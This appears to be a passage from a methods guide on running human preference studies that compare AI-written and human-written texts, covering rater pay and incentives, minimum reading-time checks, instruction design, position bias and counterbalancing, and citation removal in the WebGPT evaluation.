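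Proofreaders who fear that their work will be rejected and they won't be paid look harder for mistakes. When raters choose between articles, there is no right answer, so the same fear may lead them to guess which article the researchers want to win. The team can avoid this by telling raters that no choice is wrong and that it will reject work only from people who haven't read the articles.

A study can offer a bonus for careful reading rather than for the vote, for example by paying an extra dollar to raters who correctly answer a few questions about what each article covered. The wording of the target matters because people who know the minimum tend to aim for it. When Ho and colleagues offered a bonus for finding at least five mistakes, workers found 1.9 fewer than when the target was 25% of the mistakes that others found, although 25% of 20 mistakes is also five. A bonus for finding 100%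 of the mistakes did not clearly improve on no bonus. Any such quiz may also lead raters to hunt for facts and focus less on the prose.

### What crowd workers consider fair

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, asked American Mechanical Turk workers about pay. The lowest hourly rate they would accept for a task averaged $13.72, with a median of $12. Nearly two-thirds explained that they wanted to match what they could earn elsewhere. A 2018 analysis cited in the paper put actual median earnings on the site far lower, at $1.77 an hour.

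73% of respondents said a bonus would increase their effort, while 49% said higher ordinary pay would. Some added that a bonus is an incentive only if they trust the researcher to pay it. These are self-reports, and workers have an obvious interest in recommending higher pay, but they fit what Ho and colleagues observed.

Huang and colleagues recommend about $15 an hour and advise against paying much more, because they say very high rates attract spammers and make honest workers hurry. One worker described rushing through well-paid tasks before other people could take them all. The evidence for this is thin, and the problem may be less the rate than letting workers take as many tasks as they can. When Ho and colleagues let each worker do a given type of task only once, tripling the pay improved the results. A team that limits each rater to a few pairs can probably pay well without making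 raters rush.

Fair pay doesn't keep careless people out. Huang and colleagues paid $2.50 for a ten-minute survey, or $15 an hour, and still discarded 59 of the 207 responses as spam or incomplete. A team also can't set fair pay just by asking raters how long they took. An earlier study cited by Huang and colleagues found that workers overestimate their time by 38%, so they would report a 30-minute comparison as taking about 41 minutes.

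### Minimum-time checks

A piece rate rewards speed, so many researchers discard judgements made too quickly. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded participants who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Reading two 450-word excerpts in that time would require a speed of 1,800 words a minute. The fastest confirmed speed with comprehension is about 800, according to Education Progress, and that was in a laboratory that flashed words one at a time in the same spot. At an ordinary pace for fiction, a person reads about 130 words in 30 seconds, less than a third of the first excerpt. The rule therefore excludes people who did not read but still admits anyone who read a paragraph or two and guessed.

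Gienapp and colleagues rejected questionnaires completed in less than ten minutes, an average of 20 seconds per text. They chose 20 seconds because a fast reader can read 120 words in that time, about half of an average answer, so a rater could pass after reading half of each one. Because the limit applied to the questionnaire as a whole, a rater could also pass by clicking through most of the pairs and lingering over the last.

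The minimum time should at least grow with the length of the texts. For two 3,000-word articles, a limit of 800 words a minute gives a minimum of seven and a half minutes, and nobody who finishes sooner can have read them both. The skimmer who takes ten minutes and earns $45 an hour would still pass. Raising the minimum to 20 minutes would exclude the skimmer, but also honest readers who read slightly faster than 300 words a minute.

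Raters who know there is a minimum time can wait until it passes. In Huang and colleagues' survey, 41.5% of workers admitted that they fill a required minimum time by doing other things, and 22.4% complained that a researcher had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work on time alone, except at humanly impossible extremes. A team can reduce both problems by not telling raters the minimum, recording whether they scrolled to the end of each article, and leaving suspect votes out of the analysis while still paying for them.

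### Readers who work for nothing

In March 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of readers preferred the AI text. The quiz did not pay its raters. Paying more than 86,000 people 50 cents each would have cost over $43,000.

Ludditus' blog post *I might not be human, after all* lists the quiz's five pairs as literary fiction, fantasy, science writing, historical fiction and poetry. According to the quiz's introduction, reprinted in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*, an AI had chosen an existing piece of strong writing and produced its own version. Readers picked the sample they liked better and then saw how many others had agreed.

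Volunteers have no financial reason to hurry, but someone who mainly wants to see the result can click through without reading. If the agreement figures appeared after each pair, as the wording suggests, a reader who was often in the minority might also have started guessing what other people liked. The effect would be similar to that of an agreement bonus, but weaker.

With 86,000 readers, the margin of error from sampling readers is only about a third of a percentage point, but it doesn't account for the choice of texts, because every reader judged the same five pairs. Another blog post, *AI or Humans?* (2026), objects that Claude had picked the human samples, that some weren't especially good, and that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them. If that recognition had cut the AI's share to 30% on the poem, while 60% of readers chose the AI text in each of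 the other four pairs, the average would be 54%, compared with 60% without the poem. Adding 50 more pairs might correct this, since the poem would then have less effect on the average, but having another 86,000 readers judge the same five pairs would not.

The volunteers had also selected themselves, from among *New York Times* readers who were curious about AI writing. FlowingData (2026) notes that the passages were short and did not require sustained coherence, and guesses that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now. A newspaper quiz would not test that guess well, because few people will read 6,000 words for fun to cast one vote, and those who would are unusually patient readers. A study of long articles has to pay raters to include less patient readers.

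## What should raters be told to look for?

Researchers can let raters decide what "better" means by asking a single question, such as "Which article is better written?", or they can give them several pages of definitions, priorities and warnings. With short instructions, raters judge more like ordinary readers, but researchers won't know which qualities decided their votes. Long instructions should make raters more consistent, but partly because they are applying the researchers' idea of good writing instead of their own.

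Raters comparing the same texts can show a strong preference or hardly any, depending on which quality they are asked to judge. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with versions that a model had tried to improve. They clearly favoured the model's versions for clarity and excitement, but only slightly for authenticity.

### How instructions can produce agreement

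Suppose that in the invented encyclopedia study, one article is both clearer and more complete on 60 of the 100 topics, and the model wrote the better article on 30 of those. On the other 40 topics, the model's article is clearer and the human reference article is more complete. Without guidance, 70% of raters put clarity first. The model then wins 30 topics outright and gets 70% of the votes on the 40 split topics, for 58% overall.

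If the team tells raters to put completeness first, and they all comply, the model wins only the 30 topics. If it tells them to put clarity first, the model wins 70.

| Instruction | Win rate of the model's text | How often two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| "Which is better?" | 58% | 83% |
| Completeness comes first | 30% | 100% |
| Clarity comes first | 70% | 100% |

The last two versions have higher agreement only because of their instructions, which also account for the entire 40-point gap between them. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that they are better studies.

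Either instruction may still suit some purposes. Encyclopedia editors who care most about coverage should tell raters so, and 30% is then the figure they need. But if the team wants to know what readers prefer, ranking the qualities for raters replaces the raters' priorities with the team's. OpenAI gave raters minimal instructions in one test of WebGPT, its question-answering system.

With minimal instructions, one rater may take "better written" to mean clear sentences, while another rewards wide coverage. If they disagree, the team can't tell whether they judged the articles differently or answered different questions.

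### A detailed protocol, step by step

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes the full guidelines for its 16 raters. The raters compared reports by deep-research systems, which search for information at length and write up what they find. All 16 had at least a master's degree and could read long analytical texts in Chinese and English.

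Each page showed a research question with two reports side by side below it, labelled "Report 1" and "Report 2". The raters had to:

1. Read the question and note what it asked for, including its sub-questions, scope, intended audience and format.
2. Read the first report in full and then the second, without comparing them yet.
3. Reread the reports side by side and compare them on four dimensions.
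4. Choose one, with no ties allowed, and write one to three sentences giving the main reason.

The second step is meant to stop raters from settling on a favourite after a few paragraphs. The four dimensions are alignment (whether the report answers the question asked), usefulness, completeness and coherence. The guidelines list good and bad signs for each. For example, contradictions between sections count against coherence, and padding counts against usefulness. Only coherence is mainly about writing, so a team studying prose would need a different list.

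Lv and colleagues set no weights for the four dimensions because they wanted to record how people trade them off. But they also told raters to put alignment first, then usefulness, completeness and coherence, when the dimensions conflicted. People only have to make trade-offs when the dimensions conflict, so a rater who followed that order strictly would always have recorded the researchers' trade-offs. The order makes sense for research reports, since a well-organised answer to the wrong question is of little use, but it works against the reason for leaving out the weights.

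Before starting, each rater judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' choices on at least 16. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time, so the test is good at excluding people who aren't reading. Because it was marked against the researchers' own preferences, it may also select for raters who share their taste, although Lv and colleagues say they wanted only a shared understanding of the dimensions.

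The raters then judged 5,651 pairs, with three raters per pair and about 1,060 pairs per rater. At the average of 10 to 15 minutes per pair that Lv and colleagues suggested, each rater would have worked 175 to 265 hours. A rater who has applied the same guidelines for that long is no longer much like an ordinary reader.

Even so, the suggested 15 minutes is short for the procedure. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, reading two 1,800-word reports once takes all of it, leaving no time for the second reading or the written reason. Lv and colleagues had pairs redone if a rater finished in under three minutes, but an average reader reads only about 700 words in that time.

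They also made practice pairs 5% of each later batch and retrained anyone who scored below 80% on them "across a sliding window of 50 items". This rule has problems on either reading. If the window covers all of a rater's work, only two or three of the 50 items have known answers, so a single mistake takes the rater below 80%. If it covers only practice pairs, an average rater would have almost finished the job before the rule could apply.

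Two raters chose the same report 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.43. Agreement was highest on law and regulation (0.50) and lowest on the arts (0.35). Gienapp and colleagues' crowd raters began at 0.17 on a similar measure, but the guidelines don't explain all of the difference. Lv and colleagues' raters had more education, had already shown that they agreed with the researchers, and knew that their work would be checked. But they also had harder choices, because the researchers had removed reports with obvious faults and kept only the two best for each question.

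Lv and colleagues also tested whether a general checklist for research reports, taken from earlier work, could predict which report the raters preferred. It was right 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Criteria that GPT-5 wrote separately for each question were right 60.8% of the time, and those from a model trained on the raters' choices were right 65.7% of the time. The scoring was automated, so this is only indirect evidence about people. But it suggests that what makes a report good depends heavily on the question, which is a reason to have raters first note what the question needs instead of giving them one list for every topic.

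### How people read when they choose

Without such a procedure, many people don't read to the end. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people on Prolific compare pairs of chatbot replies. The text was blurred until people moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record what they read and in what order. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs with three raters each.

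The instructions asked people to read both replies carefully. The replies averaged only about 135 words, yet people often skipped words towards the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the reply they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. They may have recognised a poor reply early and stopped reading it. They may also have rejected some replies because they never reached the best part.

People reread something in 54% of trials. They returned to the reply they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. When they reread anything, they finished on their chosen reply 74% of the time, as though checking a decision they had already made. The third step in Lv and colleagues' guidelines therefore asks raters to reread, which people didn't do in about half of these trials, and it includes the reply they will probably reject.

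Raters who agreed were more likely to reread. But raters who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two replies, which happened in 18% of trials, and they read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds a word, against 315). Raters may go back once to confirm a choice quickly, and several times when the choice is close. These are correlations and the differences are small, so making everyone reread might not raise agreement.

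Raters who agreed had read almost the same share of the words as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%). This is only mildly reassuring, because raters who all skip the endings can agree and still miss the same contradiction in the last paragraph. The risk is probably greater with a 1,500-word article than with a short reply, although reading an article that long through a small moving window would be tedious. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of the texts.

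### Comparing freely or scoring against a list

*JudgmentBench*, the study of lawyers mentioned earlier, comes closest of these studies to directly testing whether explicit criteria help. Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers and gave them 30 realistic tasks, such as revising a clause in a warrant agreement to favour the client. Claude Opus 4.6 had written intermediate, good and excellent answers to each task.

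For some tasks, a lawyer compared the three answers in pairs and chose the better one in each, with few instructions beyond a ban on ties. For others, the lawyer scored each answer against 2 to 26 criteria that legal experts had written for that task.

| | Comparing two answers | Scoring against criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
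| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if the lawyers' combined judgements put the three levels in the intended order, and −1 if they reverse it. Combining votes makes comparison look more accurate than a single lawyer is. Each comparison had an average of 17 lawyers. If each of 17 lawyers independently has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, the majority will match it about 93% of the time. Combining scores helps much less when the list is flawed, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistake.

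The lists often failed to distinguish between the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. For example, two answers could both get the point for mentioning an exception, even if only one explained it well.

These figures are weaker evidence for comparison than they seem, because the quality levels were set by the prompts. An "excellent" answer is one the model wrote when asked for excellence in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance. Yang and colleagues consulted an experienced lawyer about the method, but nobody independently confirmed that each "excellent" answer was better than its "good" counterpart. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience matched the intended order in only 55.7% of their comparisons. They may have been less careful or valued something else.

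The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a rater who always chose the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues then had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, and their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Some of that drop may reflect useful analysis in the added text rather than a bias towards length. Still, the comparisons may have been fast partly because people can quickly see which answer is longer.

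The experiment also changed two things at once, because one group of lawyers compared answers without a list of criteria and the other used the list without comparing answers. A third group would have to use the list to choose between two answers to show whether criteria help people compare. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods in this way but did not test it.

### Telling raters to ignore a feature, or removing it

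Many guidelines also list things that should not affect the choice. Lv and colleagues warned raters that reports are not automatically better if they are longer or have more headings, bold text or citations. The 11 raters for *PaperOrchestra* also had to ignore templates and authors' names, but the rule about length was weak. It only forbade deciding "solely" on length, so raters could still decide mostly on length.

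*PaperOrchestra* gave every system the figures from the original human-written paper because some of the rival systems couldn't draw diagrams. A system could still place the figures badly, but raters didn't have to make allowances for one that had no diagrams.

Removing a difference is usually safer than asking raters to overlook it. Once raters have seen a line saying that a manuscript has already appeared at a conference, they may guess that people wrote it, and telling them to forget the line won't make them forget it. They may also try to be fair and overcorrect. Telling them to ignore authors' names may even draw their attention to names they would have skipped. Putting both manuscripts in the same plain template and deleting the names would avoid these problems with little effort.

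Some features, however, are part of the writing and can't be removed so neatly. Headings can make an article easier to follow, so removing them may penalise the better-organised article. Lv and colleagues left them in and told raters to count them only where they improved the report. Length is even harder to control because shortening an article means deciding what to cut, and Yang and colleagues' rewritten answers probably differed from the originals in more than word count. For features like these, warning raters may be the best available control, but the team should check afterwards whether the feature still predicted the votes.

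### Questions that come before the choice

Raters can also treat a questionnaire as instructions on what to look for. Raters for *PaperOrchestra* answered 12 detailed questions about each pair before making a final overall judgement. They may have based that judgement on a tally of their answers, giving a polished academic tone as much weight as scientific depth, even if they would have weighted the two differently when asked only for a preference. Conversely, a rater who already has a favourite may answer all 12 questions in its favour, which psychologists call a halo effect.

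Even a question that isn't about the articles could influence which one raters choose. Suppose the encyclopedia articles have pictures, and the team first asks, "Would pictures help readers understand this topic?" Nearly everyone says yes. Having just said that pictures are useful, raters may give them more weight when they choose between the articles, which would help whichever article has the better illustrations. If neither article has pictures, the question may have no effect.

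The team could test for this by asking half the raters about pictures before they choose and the other half afterwards. But with 300 judgements, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves would be about 11 percentage points, and more if judgements of the same topic tend to agree. The team could easily miss a shift from 58% to 64%, so it is simpler to ask all the raters about pictures last.

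Earlier tasks may have a similar effect. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study alternated between comparing and scoring, though they never used both methods on the same task. A lawyer who had just spent 15 minutes awarding points for completeness may have kept looking for it in the next comparison.

### Instructions for the encyclopedia study

The team wants to know which articles readers find better written, so it can use short instructions:

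> Read both articles in full, then pick the one you think is better written. You may weigh clarity, organisation and style as you see fit. There is no right answer, and you don't need to check any facts.

This instruction tells raters which qualities belong to writing without ranking them. Raters make their overall choice first, then answer questions about clarity, organisation and style on a separate page, and they cannot go back. Their answers give some idea of why they chose as they did, although they may adjust the answers to fit the choice they have just made.

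If the team can afford it, a second group of similar raters could judge the same pairs using a detailed guide. Suppose the model wins 58% of the votes in the first group and 45% in the second, with samples large enough to rule out chance. The team should report both figures and both sets of instructions, because an average would measure neither readers' own preferences nor how well the articles meet the guide's standard.

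## What does randomising the order of the two texts correct?

If raters always read the model's article first, its win rate reflects both their preference for the article and the effect of its position. Choosing the order at random for each comparison helps separate the two. Raters may favour one position as much as before, but each source occupies that position about half the time.

### How position can change a choice

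A reader who has just finished the second article probably remembers it better than the first, which they finished more than six minutes earlier if both are 1,500 words long. But *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reviews research finding that people remember the first and last items in a sequence best, and give higher grades to the items they remember. In a pair, one text is first and the other last, so this pattern doesn't predict which will benefit.

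The first text can also become the standard for judging the second. Leech and Chambers (2022), in *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, watched ten examiners think aloud as they ranked physical education exam scripts in packs of four. Six of them ranked each script as they finished it, and they usually placed the first one second or third provisionally. One experienced examiner deliberately started with a different script in each pack, under the impression that scripts labelled A otherwise tended to come top. Six examiners also went back to earlier scripts before settling on an order, which may reduce the effect.

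Tiredness could work in either direction. A rater who skims the second article may miss its mistakes or its best passage.

Finally, if a study forbids ties, a rater who can't decide still has to choose a text, and some people habitually choose the same side. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016), 346 people made 8,000 judgements about which of two documents was harder to read. The researchers' method flagged six people for favouring a side. One had chosen the left-hand document 19 times out of 22, and another had chosen the right-hand one 22 times out of 29. Two others had made only five or six judgements, all for the left, and may have had no such habit, since a person choosing at random picks the same side five times in a row in one case out of 16. Together, the six made only 1.4% of the judgements, but one rater who compared images for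 the same researchers chose the left image all 96 times.

### First, left or labelled A

"Order" can mean which article a rater reads first, which side of the screen an article is on, or whether it is labelled "A" or "B". These usually coincide, since people who read English tend to start on the left, where researchers tend to put text A. But a rater may start with the shorter article, or the one with a picture.

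Randomising which side each article appears on doesn't control which one raters read first. If they start with the shorter article and the model's is nearly always longer, they will read the model's article second in nearly every pair. The team can control the reading order by showing the articles one at a time, in random order, and putting them side by side only when the rater is ready to choose.

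Separating the effect of the label from the effect of position takes more work. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) does this for language models that act as judges. It estimates the effect of position by averaging over the labels, and the effect of the label by averaging over the positions. It also tests whether the label matters more in one position than in the other. A study of human raters could do the same by using four arrangements of each pair instead of two.

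A team that only wants a fair win rate needs to put the model's article first, on the left and under the label "A" in half the comparisons, but it doesn't need to know which of these features sways raters.

### The arithmetic of a position effect

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when there is no preference, and a 60% preference, with odds of 1.5, has log-odds of 0.41. A simple equation adds the effect of position to the raters' true preference:

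log-odds of choosing the model's text = true preference ± position term

The position term is added when the model's text comes first and subtracted when it comes second, so a negative term would mean that raters favour the second text. With a true preference of 60% and a position term of 0.5, the log-odds are 0.91 (a 71% win rate) when the model's text is first and −0.09 (48%) when it is second. A team that always showed the model's article first would report a large preference for it, and one that always showed it second would report a slight preference for the human article. Showing it first in half of the comparisons gives a win rate of 59%.

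| Position term | Model's text always first | Model's text always second | Each order half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| 1 | 80% | 36% | 58% |
| 2 | 92% | 17% | 54% |

Randomising the order doesn't fully remove the effect of position, as the last column shows. With a position term of 0.5, the model's win rate rises by 11.2 percentage points when its text comes first and falls by 12.4 when it comes second. The loss is larger than the gain, so the average is slightly below 60%. A larger position term brings the average closer to 50%.

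If raters have no true preference, the model's text wins 62% of the time when it is first and 38% when it is second, which averages to 50%. In this equation, a position effect therefore can't create a preference when each order appears half the time, but it can make a real one look smaller. It also adds noise, because votes that depend on position carry little information about the articles.

### When position decides most of the votes

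The pull towards 50% can be severe. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked language models to choose between products and between scientific papers, using descriptions written by people or by models. They showed each pair in both orders, but some models chose the first product most of the time. Llama-3-70b did so in 83% of trials.

To show how such a habit can hide a preference, they imagined a judge who picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content, and the model's text in 90% of the rest. Of 100 judgements, 80 go to whichever text comes first, and random ordering splits these evenly, 40 to each source. The model's text also gets 18 of the other 20, for a total of 58, so a 90% preference appears as 58%. The same arithmetic applies to human judges.

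The invented encyclopedia study also got 58%, which could reflect a mild preference in every vote or an overwhelming preference in only a fifth of them. Counting how often raters chose the first article would help the team tell these cases apart. In the second case, they would choose it about 90% of the time, because out of every 100 votes, the first article would get all 80 that don't depend on content and about half of the 20 that do.

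This makes the 80% easy to misapply. If a team finds that raters chose the first article in 80% of all comparisons, position decided only about 60% of the votes. The other 40% split evenly between first and second, bringing the first article's total to 80%. A 90% preference would then appear as 66%.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed data from a later version of the experiment, in which the judges were language models. Some runs favoured the first text and others the second. Across 27 runs, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. In the median run, the judge chose the same position in both orders for 40% of the items, so the result for those items depended on position. These results are not evidence that human raters are as extreme.

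### Random order or equal numbers?

Simple randomisation sets the order of each comparison by a coin toss, so the two orders may not occur equally often. If the model's article happens to come first in 60% of comparisons, the 71% and 48% in the first example average 61.8% instead of 59.4%, a shift of 2.4 percentage points due to chance. If it comes first in 40%, the average is 57.1%.

The chance of an uneven split depends on the number of tosses. If the encyclopedia team tosses once for each of its 100 topics and shows all three raters the same order, it has about a 6% chance of a split at least as uneven as 60/40. With 50 topics the chance is 20%. If the team tosses separately for each of its 300 judgements, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

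Counterbalancing removes this risk by showing each pair equally often in both orders. It needs an even number of raters per pair, and the encyclopedia study has three. The team could recruit a fourth, or it could show the model's article first to two raters on half the topics and to one rater on the other half. The second plan gives each order 150 judgements, which balances the overall win rate but not the result for any single topic.

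The team should also balance the order for each rater. Someone who always clicks left will then give half their votes to the model's article and half to the human one. Alternating the order would achieve this, but raters might notice the pattern, so it is safer to shuffle a list with equal numbers of both orders.

A single rater could also judge every pair in both orders. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, call this a symmetric set of comparisons and use it to measure position bias in model judges. Each text appears in each position equally often, so an unbiased judge should choose each position half the time. This is easy with a program that doesn't remember its last answer, but a person would have to read 6,000 words instead of 3,000 and would probably remember and repeat their first choice. For long articles, it makes more sense to show the two orders to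 different people.

### Estimating the order effect

A team that records the order of the texts in every comparison can also estimate how much order affected the raters' choices. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry method of 1952, which gives each text a merit score. A text's chance of winning is its merit divided by the sum of both texts' merits. If the model's article has a merit of 3 and the human article a merit of 2, the model's article wins 3 / 5, or 60%, of the time.

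In 1977, Davidson and Beaver added an order effect by multiplying the merit of whichever text comes first by a constant, which is 1 if order has no effect. Suppose the constant is 1.65, the model's article has a merit of 3 and the human article has a merit of 2. When the model's article comes first, its merit rises to 4.95 and it wins 4.95 / 6.95, or 71%, of the time. When it comes second, the human article's merit rises to 3.3, and the model's article wins 3 / 6.3, or 48%, of the time.

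These figures are the same as before because multiplying a merit by 1.65 adds 0.5 to the log-odds. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses this equivalence to trace its position term back to Davidson and Beaver. According to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), one advantage of multiplying is that the size of the order effect doesn't depend on the merits. The same calculation can represent playing at home in football or white in chess, and free software such as the package in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) includes it as a "home advantage".

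With only two sources, the team can make a rough estimate by hand. Suppose the model's article wins 71% of the time when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.90 and −0.08. Half their sum is 0.41, which converts back to a 60% preference. Half their difference is 0.49, which is the position term. This calculation corrects the bias towards 50% that remains after randomising. But with 150 independent judgements in each order, the 95% confidence interval for the position term would run from about 0.25 to 0.73, so the team could be fairly sure that order mattered but not how large its effect was.

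The estimate also depends on the position term being the same for every pair. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) criticises Davidson and Beaver's method for assuming that the order effect is constant at every level of strength. With articles, position might decide the vote between two forgettable texts but hardly matter between two that raters feel strongly about. The effect may also differ between raters. If half favour the text shown first and half favour the text shown second equally strongly, the average position term could be close to zero even though position affects every vote.

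For model judges, Żatuchin recommends recording the position of the texts in each trial and including it in the analysis, rather than discarding items where the verdict depended on position. This is good advice for human studies too, because recording the order takes almost no effort, and discarding those items isn't possible when each rater sees a pair only once.

### What researchers have measured in people

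Studies that could reveal order effects in people have had mixed results, and most used short texts. The largest apparent effect comes from a study of chatbot replies. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had at least three paid raters compare each pair of replies, with no option to call them equally good. In the combined votes, the second reply won 41.6% of pairs, the first won 36.5%, and the rest had no clear winner.

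With roughly 9,000 pairs, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of it came from "slightly better" ratings, which went to the second reply in 18.5% of pairs and to the first in 14.8%. We would expect this pattern if position mattered mainly in close decisions. However, Wang and colleagues say that stronger models may have written more of the second replies, an explanation that counterbalancing would have ruled out.

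If position explains the whole gap, its effect is small. The second reply won 53% of the pairs that had a winner, which corresponds to a position term of −0.13. In the earlier example, a term of that size would change a true 60% preference to 57% if the model's text always came first and to 63% if it always came second.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports no overall effect on people's choices in another dataset of chatbot replies. People chose the second reply almost exactly 50% of the time when the order was random. The three language models that judged the same replies all favoured the second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. The human result makes a large shared bias unlikely, but some people could still favour the first reply and others the second, so that their biases cancel out.

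Showing people the same pair in both orders can reveal a habit of favouring the first or second text. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* with 75 experienced Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker received $2.50 to judge 15 pairs of short answers twice, once in each order. In 20% of pairs, on average, workers chose the same position both times and so switched answers. The figure for random choice was 24% or 25%.

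The 20% figure for human workers could reflect a position habit, indecision or both. A worker who guessed with no preference for either position would choose the first position in both orders in about a quarter of pairs, and the second in both orders in another quarter. A bias shows up as a difference between those two shares, but Koo and colleagues report only the larger one for the human workers. With a true preference of 60% and a position term of 0.5, a rater who judged afresh each time would choose the first position twice in 37% of pairs and the second twice in 14%. Without a position term, both shares would be 24%. Workers may also have remembered some answers, which would have made them look more consistent.

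Human verdicts were more consistent in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and model judges in several languages. *PARIKSHA* repeated a random 10% of pairs with the options reversed, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. Undecided raters could decline to pick a winner instead of defaulting to the side they favoured, which may explain some of the difference from Koo and colleagues' result, though the texts and raters also differed.

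*Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (Dery, 2022) looked for order effects over a longer period. University students graded 8 to 12 class presentations, each as soon as it ended. When students gave two projects the same grade, they used an app to choose the better one. The 244 students analysed, across ten sessions, showed no significant tendency to favour earlier projects (p = 0.39) or later ones (p = 0.91). Presentation order also had no significant effect on the share of top grades.

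These results are weak evidence that order doesn't matter, because the test could easily have missed a modest effect. To look for a preference for earlier or later projects, Dery counted how often a student had ranked all the equally graded projects exactly in order of appearance or in reverse. The comparison with chance seems to have used five percentages, one for each grade, and those for later projects ranged from 10% to 43%.

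None of these experiments measured how order affects people's choice between two articles of 1,500 words or more. With long articles, raters have more time to forget the first text and are more likely to tire during the second. But they also have more evidence about quality, which may make the choice easier and order less important. Until someone tests this, a study of long-form writing should counterbalance the order and report the win rate for each order separately.

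### Across a session

Raters usually judge several pairs, so the order of the pairs can matter as well as the order within each pair. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* reports that people most often rank later items in a sequence higher, and that their judgement of one item can depend on the items before it. Pairwise comparison gives some protection, because a rater who becomes more generous over time judges both articles in a pair more generously and may still choose the same one.

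Tiredness is harder to correct by randomising the order. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) describes earlier experiments on judging how relevant documents are to a topic. In 1988, Eisenberg and Barry gave people 15 document descriptions on paper, in increasing or decreasing order of relevance. People underestimated the most relevant ones when they came first, and the researchers recommended a random order. Huang and Wang later found no order effect with 5 documents or with 75, and suspected that the people with 75 were too exhausted to judge carefully. A study can therefore show no order effect because its raters have stopped paying attention.

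The team can shuffle the topics separately for each rater so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. It should also balance which article comes first in both the early and late parts of the session, since a tired rater may start skipping the second article.

Shuffling doesn't help if raters learn to recognise a source. After several pairs, they may notice that one article in each pair always has a similar style, and start voting for or against it. Suppose raters choose the model's article 60% of the time in their first five pairs, but only 50% in the next five because they have begun to recognise it. The average is 55% whatever order the topics come in.

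The best protection is to give each rater fewer pairs. Two 1,500-word articles take just under 18 minutes to read and judge, so four pairs take about 70 minutes. The encyclopedia team would need 75 raters for its 300 judgements, and each rater could see the model's article first in two pairs and second in the other two. The team could then compare votes on raters' first pairs with votes on their fourth pairs. With 75 votes in each group, this comparison would reveal a large shift but could easily miss a small one.

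## What does removing citations hide, and what does it leave visible?

Unlike randomising the order of two texts, citation removal changes the texts themselves. Before raters see them, the researchers delete the citation markers, links and reference lists. They do this partly because citations can impress readers who never open them, and partly because raters may guess which text a machine wrote if only one has citations.

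### WebGPT, an early example

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser and answer questions in a paragraph or so. The model saved passages from the pages it visited and cited them by number. The questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. For each question, the strongest version of the model wrote 64 answers, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked the best.

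The researchers compared the model's answers with two kinds of human writing. The first was answers by people who had researched the questions with the same browser. Both sets of answers kept their references, and raters followed detailed instructions that stressed relevance, coherence and trustworthy support. The raters preferred the model's answer 56% of the time.

The second test compared the model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Reddit answers seldom have citations, so the researchers deleted all citations and references from the model's answers. They also worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary users want, so they hired new contractors who had never seen the criteria and gave them minimal instructions. These contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time, counting each tie as half a win, as in the first test.

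| | Against people using the browser | Against Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|
| References | Kept in both answers | Deleted from the model's answers |
| Raters | Familiar with the detailed criteria | New contractors |
| Instructions | Detailed | Minimal |
| Win rate of the model's text | 56% | 69% |

The human answers, the raters and the instructions changed along with the citations, so the 13-point gap doesn't measure the effect of removing citations alone. The Reddit answers may have been easier to beat. To isolate the effect of citations, the researchers would have had to show the same pairs to similar raters, with citations for half the raters and without them for the other half.

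Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% more meaningful, for four reasons:

- **Fact-checking.** Without references, it is hard to tell whether an answer is accurate, even with a search engine.
- **Objectivity.** Minimal instructions make it harder to know why raters chose as they did.
- **Blinding.** The model's style differed from that of Reddit answers even without citations. Some Reddit answers also contained links, which raters had to leave unopened but could still see.
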